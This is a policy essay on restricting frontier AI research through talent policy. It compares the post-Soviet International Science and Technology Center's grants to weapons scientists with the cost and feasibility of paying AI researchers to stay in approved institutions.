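Experts can also avoid a rule without leaving the country. In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. The research remained legal, so some scientists continued it with private donations. In 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion of state money on the field. An AI rule that covered only large companies could similarly shift work to small ones, including "stealth" start-ups, which some AI workers are already leaving large companies to join.

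Secret work is the hardest to measure because officials learn only of projects that come to light. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist on leave from his university, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite Chinese guidelines against it. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans, but none stopped him. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. He wanted recognition and chose to make his work public, but someone building general AI for money or power might keep it secret.

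### A national lead or a worldwide slowdown

How much displacement a government can tolerate depends on what it wants. Carnegie's shares allow a rough estimate of the effect. If an American ban on some kind of AI research led a tenth of the researchers working in the United States to move to China, the American share would fall from 34% to about 31% and the Chinese share would rise from 41% to about 44%. China's lead on this measure would grow from 7 percentage points to nearly 14. A government that wants to stay ahead would regard that as a serious loss, in addition to the research its remaining experts could no longer do.

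For a government that wants to slow AI worldwide, researchers already abroad are a larger problem than those who would leave. About 66% of the sample already worked outside the United States, and the same departures would raise that only to about 69%. If China adopted the same ban, the ban would then cover roughly three-quarters of the sample. The sample consists of conference authors, so the shares may differ for people who can build frontier AI.

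A worldwide slowdown therefore needs similar controls in every country that could receive the experts. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the Hoover Institution's argument that American visa curbs and export controls can no longer close the talent gap with China by themselves. They would be even less able to slow Chinese research. Governments would have to agree on which work to restrict, ban employers in their countries from hiring people for it, and tell each other when someone with the relevant skills moved.

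Each government would also be tempted to stay out and recruit the experts the others had restricted. China has created a visa for young scientists and engineers, and Britain has a £54 million fund to recruit researchers, as Kraus notes. In 2004 the UN Security Council did oblige every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, but governments have carried out the resolution unevenly, and it deals largely with materials that inspectors can look for.

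If all the likely destinations joined an agreement, experts would gain much less by moving abroad, though the most determined might turn to secret work instead. The number of countries that must join depends on how many chips training takes. If it takes tens of thousands, the agreement can start with the few countries that have that many, but if thirty are enough, almost every country would need to join.

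## Paying weapons scientists to do other work: the International Science and Technology Center

A government can pay experts to do other work instead of restricting them. The largest attempt followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, when the United States, Europe and Japan paid tens of thousands of scientists, many of them former weapons researchers, to do civilian work through the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. Only a handful of Russian weapons scientists reportedly helped foreign weapons programmes afterwards, but nobody has established how many would have done so without the money. The approach suited people who were poor, short of work and employed at institutes that a cooperative government could identify. Very little of this is true of AI researchers today, though an international halt to AI development could change that.

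### The problem in 1992

By the mid-1990s, the laboratory at Arzamas-16 said it was receiving about a quarter of its pre-1991 state funding. A mid-level Russian researcher earned about $100 a month, according to the US National Academies, and many institutes paid salaries months late. Some people were desperate. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons laboratory, recalled in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992. He apparently received no reply.

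Germany proposed an international fund for weapons scientists in 1991. The United States, Russia, Japan and the European Community signed an agreement to create the Center in November 1992, but the Russian parliament delayed it for a year. Opponents said that diplomatic immunity would let the Center's foreign staff spy, and that its audits would give outsiders access to secret sites. After President Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in October 1993, the four parties agreed to start under a temporary protocol, and the Center opened in March 1994.

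### From proposal to payment

A team of scientists wrote a proposal that named its members and described their experience. Their institute sent it to their government, which could block it. If officials approved the proposal, they also certified that the weapons scientists it named had weapons expertise. The Center then checked the proposal and passed it to the governments that provided the money.

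Officials in Washington then considered about 1,000 proposals a year, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review by the American Congress's audit agency. Scientists from the national laboratories and elsewhere judged whether the research was worth doing. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments checked whether the projects conflicted with American policy or had possible military uses. They turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because a similar rocket could launch several warheads. They also wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team.

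Each government chose which projects to fund, and the Center's board formally approved them at meetings two or three times a year. The average project cost about $320,000 and lasted 30 months, according to *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (1998) by Alessi and Lehman, who both served on the board.

The Center sent tax-free payments directly to scientists' personal bank accounts. An institute could take at most 10% of a project's cost for overheads such as heating. In 2001 senior weapons scientists received $20 to $22 for each day they worked on a project, when the average Russian worker earned about $4 a day. Full-time work at that rate would bring in more than $400 a month.

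Few scientists worked on the projects full-time. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects spent four and a half months or less on them. But at $21 a day, four and a half months of work paid about $2,000, more than a year's pay at $100 a month.

Scientists had to report every quarter. Project managers were supposed to visit at least once a year, and auditors from the U.S. Defense Department checked the accounts and the technical work. GAO examined 35 projects and found that the staff followed these procedures. But the auditors had no right to ask what a scientist did during the rest of the year. At Arzamas-16, some of the equipment they needed to see was in secret areas, and some Russian staff suspected that visitors from countries without nuclear weapons were looking for weapons technology.

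### The sister programmes and the end in Russia

Ukraine did not want to depend on an organisation based in Moscow, so the United States, Canada and Sweden helped it set up a smaller centre in Kyiv. The US Department of Energy also ran its own programmes. One, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, paid scientists for civilian work and tried to create permanent jobs for them with American companies' help.

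| Programme | Years | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow Center | Funded projects from 1994; left Russia in 2015 | More than $860 million and about 74,000 participants by 2012 |
| Kyiv centre | Funded projects from 1995 | $45 million by March 2001 |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention | From 1994 | 16,770 participants by April 2007 |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative, for jobs in Russia's closed cities | 1998 to 2006 | About $16 million by December 2000 |

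The Moscow totals come from the National Research Council's *International Science and Technology Center* (2013) and include work in other former Soviet republics. They amount to about $11,600 per participant, including equipment and overheads, which is very little by the standards of most weapons programmes or of AI companies.

In 2004 the Energy Department began helping scientists in Iraq and Libya as well. By May 2007, 97% of the money spent on the Libyan work had gone to the department's own laboratories for management and oversight.

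Russia announced in August 2010 that it would leave the Center. Sergei Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington, who had negotiated the original agreement, said its mission had been accomplished. Security concerns may also have contributed to the decision. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard, said in *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (The Moscow Times, 2011) that the Russian security service had long worried that scientists on joint projects might let secrets slip. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, and the Center moved to Astana, Kazakhstan.

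### What the evaluations found

The first major outside assessment, the National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996), was favourable. The Council's committee visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists. It concluded that the Center had met its main aim of giving weapons scientists other work, and found no sign that grants had paid for military research. The committee was less impressed with the Center's efforts to turn research into commercial products. It also thought the Center had neglected biological and chemical weapons scientists, who made up only 7% of those it funded.

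However, the committee mostly asked people who were receiving grants or hoped for more of them. It also assessed a modest aim, which the Center could meet by providing work, whether or not anyone would otherwise have sold their skills. Grants covered about half of a researcher's time on average, and the Center's officials said they had never meant to stop all weapons work in Russia, only to stop the skills from spreading to other countries.

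*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) came closer to measuring that risk, with a survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture by Ball, 21% said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. The share was 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among the rest. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because half of the sample had received grants, which would make the overall share about 18.5%. But a small error would not remove the 13-point gap between the two groups.

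The grants may have made people less willing to go, or the winners may already have had better prospects or more Western friends. Scientists with Western grants were less willing to go than those with only Russian ones, so the ability to win a grant probably does not explain the whole difference. Applicants whom Western funders had turned down would be a fairer comparison group, since they had wanted the same money. They made up only 12% of the sample, or roughly 70 people, and Ball grouped them with people who had never applied.

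The survey has other weaknesses. The atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so Ball and Gerber could not question the people who designed nuclear weapons. The State Department paid for the survey through its programme for the Center, whose work the survey was meant to evaluate. Finally, many people who would consider a job in Iran would never take one.

Scientists who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to go than other scientists. The Center's rules therefore selected people who could do harm, but probably not those most likely to do it.

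At least one related programme also selected its participants poorly. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payments on 97 projects in the Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. Of the 6,453 people paid, 3,472 (54%) had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to individuals. GAO also found 972 participants who were born in 1970 or later and so were unlikely to have worked on Soviet weapons.

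Officials had little chance of doing better, because the Russian government would not hand over scientists' résumés and the lists of people kept changing. On one project the department approved a team of 27 but paid 152. Some of the 54% may have been useful, because a weapons scientist who moves into medicine needs colleagues who know medicine. But the 46% figure relied on scientists' own accounts of their experience, and institute managers knew that a team with more weapons scientists was more likely to get money. In The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists*, the political scientist Sharon Weiner estimates that at least half of the American programmes' resources went to people with no relevant weapons skills.

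These findings come from a separate programme with its own rules, so they do not apply directly to the Center. But the Center also had to take other people's word for who was a weapons scientist, so some of the same waste seems likely.

### Danilenko and the offers from Iran

In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign expert had given Iran important help with technology that could be used in a nuclear weapon. Other sources identified the expert as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had spent 30 years at one of the two main Soviet nuclear weapons design institutes. The agency said the expert was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly to help make tiny diamonds with explosives. Danilenko denies helping Iran's nuclear programme and says his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

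Danilenko would not have qualified for a grant in any case, because the American programmes covered only people who still worked at their institutes, and he had left his in 1989. If the reports about him are right, the programmes had no way to reach the expert who may have mattered most to Iran.

Iran also tried to recruit biologists, offering former Soviet bioweapons scientists up to $5,000 a month, according to *Bioweapons from Russia*, an article by biological weapons expert Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology. The Center's grants paid $400 to $700 a month. Most of the scientists refused Iran's offers, but some told The New York Times that at least five colleagues had gone. Tucker thinks few Russians wanted to leave their family and friends for an unfamiliar country, even for far more money. *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (Shalkovskyi, 2002) also concludes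 that very few chemical and biological weapons experts left, although Iran and Syria did hire some.

Scientists could pass on their skills without emigrating. Tucker worried about "moonlighting by modem", in which they would help foreign programmes by email from their own desks. Foreign students could also come to Russia. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranians at a technical university in St Petersburg on security grounds (Parrish and Robinson 2000). By 2003, according to Carrigan, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

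### Whether the money kept weapons institutes alive

Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official who ran a think tank on nuclear proliferation, argued in 2011 that the Center had probably undone any good it achieved, because it supported "these institutes, which are weapons institutes". The Center's grants could help an institute make weapons without paying for them directly. If the Center covered half of a physicist's pay, the institute could spend what it saved on something else. Directors were able to move a grant holder's ordinary salary to colleagues who had no grant.

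The 2007 review supports Sokolski's argument. Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that the auditors contacted said the Energy Department's money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Some of those scientists might otherwise have moved to the West. The programme was meant to reduce the danger from ageing Soviet experts, but part of its money went towards replacing them.

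Ryan replied that Russia's weapons institutes were little threat to the United States compared with those of Iran or North Korea, and that the two countries were "not on the verge of war". That argument has looked much weaker since Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A better reply is that the Center spent too little to matter much to the Russian military. In 2011 Russia was starting a $700 billion programme to modernise its forces by 2020, about 800 times what the Center had spent on projects in all countries. Supporters also pointed out that Russia would go on studying dangerous microbes with or without help, and that joint projects got American scientists into laboratories that had once been top secret.

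The comparison with the military budget is less reassuring for the 1990s. The Center supplied 10% to 50% of the budget at some of the institutes the National Research Council visited in that decade. Sokolski's objection is therefore strongest for the years when scientists were poorest and the risk of losing them was greatest. Paying them was probably still the better choice then, but it was much harder to justify by 2007, when a senior Russian atomic energy official told the auditors that Russia's scientists no longer posed a risk. The Energy Department had no plan for ending its programme and was still funding 17 institutes that the State Department thought no longer needed help.

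### The missing comparison

The feared exodus of weapons scientists never came, as the Center's supporters point out, but few might have left even without the Center. Russia still restricted travel by people who knew important secrets, and the National Research Council's committee thought that isolation and tight control of movement had kept the risk lower at Arzamas-16 than elsewhere. Many people wanted to stay at home. Foreign demand may also have been weak, since states that succeeded in building nuclear weapons had relied mostly on their own scientists. Carrigan notes that official and academic reviews found the redirection programmes slow to make progress, which makes it harder to credit them with preventing an exodus.

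As a rough calculation, suppose the grants caused the whole 13-percentage-point gap in Ball and Gerber's survey, and that the same gap applied to all 74,000 participants. The Center would then have made about 9,600 people unwilling to consider working for one of the four countries. If one in a thousand of them would really have gone, the Center prevented about ten departures at roughly $90 million each. If one in a hundred would have gone, it prevented 96 at about $9 million each. Both rates are guesses, and applying the gap to all participants is generous because many had no weapons skills. Still, $90 million might be a fair price for keeping one good bomb designer out of a hostile programme, but far too much for keeping a junior chemist at home.

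The Center could have learned more by following the teams that just missed a grant and comparing them with the teams that just got one. Alessi and Lehman say that it had more technically sound proposals than it could fund, and that American officials ranked the proposals they received. Governments that fund a similar programme should plan this comparison at the start, because it costs little and would be nearly impossible to reconstruct later.

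### Whether AI researchers fit the same conditions

**Unemployment.** Soviet weapons scientists had lost their main customer, but leading AI companies are hiring quickly and competing for the same people, so a researcher who is offered other work would have to give up a good job to take it. An international ban on training frontier models would put AI researchers in a position much closer to that of Russian weapons scientists in 1992. The leading laboratories may have around 10,000 technical staff between them, and many of them would suddenly need other work. Some would be angry, and a few might consider moving to a country outside the agreement.

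**Low pay.** A grant of $400 to $700 a month was several times a Russian scientist's salary. Paying AI experts to do other work would be extremely expensive. OpenAI's British staff cost an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, and at that rate everything the Center spent on projects by 2012 would pay for 110 people for less than three years. Students, university researchers and people in poorer countries would cost less, and they matter more if general AI needs only a few dozen chips.

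The Soviet Union had concentrated its weapons research in several hundred institutes, so Western governments knew where to send application forms even when they did not know the scientists' names. The large AI companies are just as easy to find, but officials would miss an outsider working alone on an unfamiliar algorithm, or an engineer who left a laboratory last year, for the same reason that the American programmes would have missed Danilenko.

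One advantage of grants over a compulsory register is that they give people a reason to come forward. A salary and some chips might attract a student with an odd idea about how brains learn, who would never volunteer for a government list. But the Russian experience suggests that many applicants would exaggerate. Reviewers would also have to read the ideas, so a programme meant to contain a dangerous method could spread it.

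The Center operated with the consent of Russia, which helped found it, gave it offices and approved every Russian project. But that consent was limited. Four biological institutes under the defence ministry had never submitted a proposal by 2001, and Russia later left the Center once it no longer needed the money. China is unlikely to let a foreign fund pay its best AI researchers to work on something else, since it now reportedly requires many of them to get permission to travel. The United States would be unlikely to accept a Chinese fund for researchers in California. Each government could pay its own experts to do other work, but a government that wants to stay ahead in AI has little reason to do so.

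The Center was also lucky that most of the scientists it worried about did not want to leave a modest living at home for well-paid weapons work in Tehran or Pyongyang. For an AI researcher, the work that a regulator fears may be the most interesting job available, with friendly colleagues and a good salary in a pleasant city. Many also believe that they are doing good. Paying AI researchers to give up such work would therefore cost much more than paying weapons scientists to turn down jobs they did not want.

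For these reasons, a copy of the Center would be a poor way to slow AI companies today. It could work better after governments had agreed to stop certain research, because the agreement would put researchers out of work and provide their governments' consent.

### What an AI programme could pay for

AI safety research is the obvious choice of other work for AI experts. It aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they do not. Many people who can build frontier models could do it well, and some already want to, so switching to it would be easier for them than moving to an unrelated field.

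Safety work can also make AI more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, partly to make AI follow human wishes. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. The method then helped to make ChatGPT a commercial success. Benchmarks that measure dangerous abilities can have a similar effect, because they give developers a score to improve, and AI agents are already good at improving scores.

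The difficulty is worse for a method that nobody has found yet. To make a brain-like learning algorithm safe, a researcher first has to work out roughly how it would learn, and that knowledge may be most of what someone needs to build it. A grant for this safety research could therefore fund the discovery the programme was meant to prevent.

The Center dealt with a milder version of this problem. Its funders could reject a rocket proposal because the military use was easy to see. Biology proposals were harder to judge, since research on attack and defence looks almost the same until the last stages of making a weapon. Reviewers of an AI programme could require researchers to delay publishing results that would make training cheaper or models more capable. They would need to know the field very well to identify those results, and would sometimes misjudge them.

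Funders could avoid most of the danger by paying for work further from the frontier, such as using existing AI models in medicine or climate science. A researcher who spent five years on that would also fall behind on the latest training methods, which a regulator might welcome. But many researchers would find the work dull. Half-time grants like those the Center offered would also not be enough, because someone could develop a new algorithm in the other half of the week.

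Work on verifying AI agreements may be the best compromise. The Center funded research on arms control verification, and an AI version could pay experts to develop ways to check what a cluster of chips is computing or detect a hidden training run. This work requires people who understand how such runs work, and it probably does little to make models more capable. It would also be useful to the governments that had just put those people out of work. This work could not employ all 10,000 experts, so funders would have to decide whose skills worried them most. Ball and Gerber's results suggest that funders could not use a list of past employers to predict who was likely to leave.

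## What it costs to keep elite AI researchers in approved institutions

A government could also pay AI experts to continue frontier work only in approved institutions, where officials can oversee it. Paying the few hundred most sought-after researchers enough to accept this might cost $6 billion to $12 billion a year. That is 1% to 2% of what the four largest cloud companies plan to spend on data centres and AI chips in 2026, so a rich country could afford it. The money is much less certain to keep researchers in those institutions. Many researchers who were already extremely well paid changed employers in 2026, though most of the best-known went to another leading AI company.

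### What researchers earn

The most reliable figures are averages for whole companies. Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month (nearly $1.3 million a year), according to the company filing cited in Kabir (2026), *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. About $1.1 billion of that, or 65%, was stock, according to 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*. The average includes lawyers and salespeople, so researchers presumably cost more. OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees stock worth $1.5 million each on average, according to data that investors saw, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. In 2016, DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each, by a New York Times estimate.

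Stock can end up worth far more than these figures suggest. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. At that price, the shares tied to employees' options and stock awards were worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per worker, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). These amounts don't subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options. The gains are uneven, and at least 400 early employees will have $100 million or more (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*).

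Pay for individual researchers is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates annual pay at $50,000 for university postdocs, $1 million for most researchers at frontier laboratories and over $30 million for the stars. In China, 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that ordinary researchers on large models earn 2 to 3 million yuan ($280,000 to $420,000) and that a handful of people at each company earn more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million). But ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts elite packages at up to 20 million yuan, so the higher figure may be rumour.

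The largest pay figures in the news are mostly offers. Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package worth up to $1.5 billion if he earned the top bonuses and Meta's shares did very well. He turned it down and joined Meta months later for an undisclosed sum, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Kabir's article implies that he accepted a billion-dollar package, but the Journal's more detailed account is probably right.

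Reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million are disputed. *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (宁明亮, 2026) reports that Altman and an Anthropic co-founder both confirmed that Meta was making large offers, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus. In 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.AI and rehire its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who made hundreds of millions of dollars from his shares (凤凰网, *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？*, 2026).

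| Kind of evidence | Case | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Company filing | Anthropic, all staff, 2026 | $1.3 million a year on average |
| Data shown to investors | OpenAI, all staff, 2025 | $1.5 million in stock on average |
| Completed deal | Shazeer and Google, 2024 | Hundreds of millions, for shares in his company |
| Declined offer | Meta to Tulloch, 2025 | Up to $1.5 billion |
| Disputed report | Meta signing bonuses, 2025 | Up to $100 million |

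These pay gaps can arise without the stars being thirty times as able as their colleagues. Epoch AI gives the example of a laboratory that can run only ten large experiments at once. A star learns something useful from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers helps little, because they tend to learn from the same two. The laboratory sells the result to hundreds of millions of users, so it will pay a great deal for the third insight.

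A regulator who paid only the very best to stay in approved institutions would miss many researchers who are nearly as good, and a foreign laboratory could hire them for much less.

### What governments may pay

Most American federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, and roughly the same limit applied at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Officials can approve more for a small number of critical posts, up to $250,600 that year, and anything higher needs the president's agreement. The British AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 (about $190,000) in 2025, combining a civil service salary of about £69,000 with an allowance of about £76,000. Anthropic's average cost per employee is more than six times either country's usual maximum.

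The American government also has special ways to bring in outsiders, but the Institute for Law & AI finds problems with the three most promising:

- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow someone and share the cost with the person's employer, but the employer cannot be a for-profit company, which excludes the frontier laboratories.
- Agencies can hire experts and consultants from companies, but may not give them work that regular employees already do.
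- Schedule A, an exception to normal hiring rules, allows a wider range of work but has no way to share the cost.

Even these routes usually take three to six months. Conflict-of-interest rules can also require people to sell stock or stay out of decisions that affect it. Someone with $40 million in Anthropic shares might well refuse a government job for that reason alone.

The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies have so much more talent partly because they can pay much higher salaries. He said the imbalance could not "easily be corrected", according to openparliament.ca.

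### A simple cost model

The annual cost of keeping a group of experts in approved institutions is:

cost = number of people × (market pay + premium for restrictions)

The pay premium compensates researchers for vetting, travel limits and not being able to publish or start a company. Nobody knows how large it would have to be, so the table shows costs for premiums of 25% and 100% of market pay.

| Pool | Market pay each | No premium | 25% premium | 100% premium |
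|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people who can build a frontier model from start to finish | $20 million | $6 billion | $7.5 billion | $12 billion |
| 3,000 experienced researchers and engineers | $2 million | $6 billion | $7.5 billion | $12 billion |
| 30,000 people with related skills | $500,000 | $15 billion | $18.8 billion | $30 billion |

Every input is an assumption. The pool sizes are round numbers within the range of published estimates. The $20 million is between Epoch AI's figures for ordinary laboratory staff and for star researchers, and the $2 million is somewhat above Anthropic's average. The $500,000 is a guess for a mixed group that includes academics and people in countries with lower pay.

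These sums are small for the AI industry. 宁明亮 puts the four largest cloud companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at more than $700 billion, and even the most expensive case in the table is about 4% of that. Anthropic alone has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power over the coming years, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

Keeping the 300 star researchers could cost nearly as much as the budget of the US National Science Foundation, which has about $9 billion a year and funds much of the country's university research.

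The cost to the government depends on who employs the researchers. If they stay at companies that already pay them, the government has to pay only the premium, which at 25% is $1.5 billion for either of the smaller pools. Anthropic's staff costs were 15% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so its customers in effect pay its researchers' existing salaries. If the government forbids the products that earn this revenue, it may have to cover the whole salary.

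But a real ban would also lower market pay. 宁明亮 argues that the highest salaries reflect what a company fears losing if a rival hires the person, so they would fall if the race ended or talent stopped being the bottleneck. Retention pay is therefore likely to be highest while other companies or countries are still bidding for researchers, which is also when a government would most want it to work.

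### Whether money makes people stay

An employer can raise a lot of money and still lose its leading people. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and raised about $2 billion that July. By the following July, four of her co-founders had left.

| Researcher | Moves | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | To Meta in late 2025; announced he was leaving Meta in September 2026 | Unclear |
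| Barret Zoph | To OpenAI in January 2026; to Google that August | A disagreement with Murati, for the first move |
| Luke Metz | To OpenAI in January 2026; to Meta that August | None given |
| Lilian Weng | Left in July 2026, reportedly for OpenAI | Her health, and a wish for a more focused job |

Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, quote a former OpenAI researcher who said the January departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". The shares Thinking Machines could offer were riskier than stock in Google or OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman also suggest that the start-up may have had too few chips and that its unclear product plans frustrated some staff.

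None of the new employers seems to have secured lasting loyalty either. Zoph spent only about seven months at OpenAI before becoming a research vice president at Google (IT之家, *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发*, 2026). Metz joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs at almost the same time (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026). Tulloch put off leaving Meta until it had launched a new family of models (Albergotti, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, 2026), so he may have stayed a little longer out of a sense of duty than he would have for the pay alone.

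Shazeer left Google again after about 20 months, this time for OpenAI. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three senior colleagues left to found a company called Discovery Loop. 万天南 (2026) writes in *年薪千万不如估值百亿* that Google tried hard to keep them, but they wanted to escape the inertia of a large organisation. Google then planned to invest in the new company. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI companies were racing to build something uncontrollable, a concern that more pay would not have addressed.

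The statistics are less clear than these stories. In one dataset that 宁明亮 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The same data put the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years, but that could reflect hiring rather than turnover. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% that year, so about 60% of them would have been there for less than a year even if nobody had left. News reports also cover people who leave and ignore those who stay. Of the nearly 300 authors on DeepSeek's V4 report, 万天南 counts only ten core researchers marked as having left.

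Most of the famous moves would also matter less to a regulator than to the companies involved. If a government had approved OpenAI, Google and Meta, Zoph and Metz would have spent all of 2026 in approved institutions, except for their last days at Thinking Machines. Dean's start-up would concern a regulator more, because officials would have to decide quickly whether to approve it.

Researchers still spread secrets when they move between approved companies. 智能涌现 reports that some Chinese researchers describe their team's methods in job interviews before they resign.

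### Entrants, bargaining and founders' shares

High pay would encourage more people to qualify for the list. If 3,000 people each received $2 million a year and the list grew by 20% a year, it would include nearly 7,500 people after five years and cost about $15 billion a year. Some of the newcomers would have learned to build frontier AI because the government paid for that skill, so the programme would enlarge the group it was meant to contain. The Center in Moscow had a milder version of this problem, since it paid people who may never have worked on weapons. A government could close the list on a fixed date, but the payments would then give it no influence over anyone who learned the skill later.

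People already on the list could ask for more money. An official who believes that one departure could be catastrophic would find it hard to refuse, and the others would soon hear of any raise. Raising pay for all 300 stars from $20 million to $100 million each would increase the annual cost from $6 billion to $30 billion, before any premium. A published pay scale would make it easier to refuse, but the most valuable people might leave. The government's bargaining position may improve over time, since Axios reports that some researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI automates more of their work. But that expectation also gives them a reason to take the best offer now.

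Pay is hardest to set for researchers who could found their own companies, because nobody knows what their shares would be worth. Lin Junyang, who had led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026. 万天南 reports that investors soon valued his new company at $2 billion, although it had no product, revenue or public name. A founder who kept a fifth of such a company would hold $400 million on paper, equal to twenty years of pay at $20 million a year. That stake might end up worthless, but Anthropic's seven co-founders now have about $19.9 billion each.

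Even a company about to list its shares is hard to value. On 10 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The final price eight days later made the employees' pool worth $14 billion to $36 billion more than that range implied. A government trying to match the payoff a founder hopes for would be matching a figure that is mostly the founder's own guess. It could do more to lower the payoff founders expect, for example by refusing to approve start-ups that do the restricted work.

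### Vesting, chips and paid leave

Employers usually try to keep researchers by granting stock that vests only if they stay. Competition has weakened this incentive. OpenAI has sped up vesting for new employees, and some packages at Google and Meta can be converted to cash within months. Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, when many of them will be able to retire.

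A government could offer deferred pay that researchers would keep if they moved between approved institutions but forfeit if they left for unapproved work. Suppose it added $10 million a year to a top researcher's pay and held each payment for five years. From the fifth year onwards, the researcher would have about $50 million to lose by leaving. This would probably keep most people, though a rival that badly wanted one of them could pay the $50 million itself.

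An approved institution that already has chips can offer researchers access to computing power at no extra cost. Top researchers told Axios that they care a great deal about this access, along with influence over what a company builds and freedom to choose their approach. A start-up that cannot get chips has little to offer them. Approved institutions would lose this advantage if general AI needed only thirty chips.

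Paid leave could protect recent secrets. A researcher who resigned would stay on full pay for, say, a year and agree not to do competing work. Google DeepMind has reportedly used arrangements like this in Britain. If a tenth of the 3,000 researchers left each year and drew $2 million each, the leave would cost $600 million a year. Most improvements to language models would be outdated within a year, but an algorithm that nobody else had found would still be valuable, as Zippe's centrifuge was. California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements, so Congress would probably have to override state law.

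### Companies or a public laboratory

Researchers are easier to retain at private companies, which already employ most of them, own the chips and can pay in stock. But that stock is worth more if the companies' models become more capable, so it also rewards researchers for work a regulator may want to slow. Approval could also protect a few companies from competition, and they would lobby to keep that protection.

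A public laboratory could pay people for caution or for keeping a result secret, and would have no products to launch. It would not have to follow civil service pay scales. Contractors run the American nuclear weapons laboratories, for example, and in 2025 the government reimbursed them for up to $671,000 of each employee's annual pay, with possible exceptions for scientists and engineers. That limit is about half of Anthropic's average cost per employee. Some people would accept less for work they believed in, as many nuclear scientists do. Anthropic's leaders reportedly worry about recruits who come for the money, which suggests they also think belief in the work matters.

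Computing power would cost more than salaries. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, more than a year's pay for the 300 stars, even with a 25% premium. A public laboratory that tried to compete in every area of frontier AI would need a budget of that size and would probably still lose people to companies.

This approach would work much better for a single secret algorithm that needs few chips. If thirty people knew the method, paying each of them $25 million a year would cost $750 million a year, and the laboratory's computing bill would be trivial. Congress would have to lift the pay limits, but it might agree to do so for so few people. However, they could continue the work elsewhere without anything from the laboratory, so the money and their own sense of responsibility would have to be enough to keep them there.
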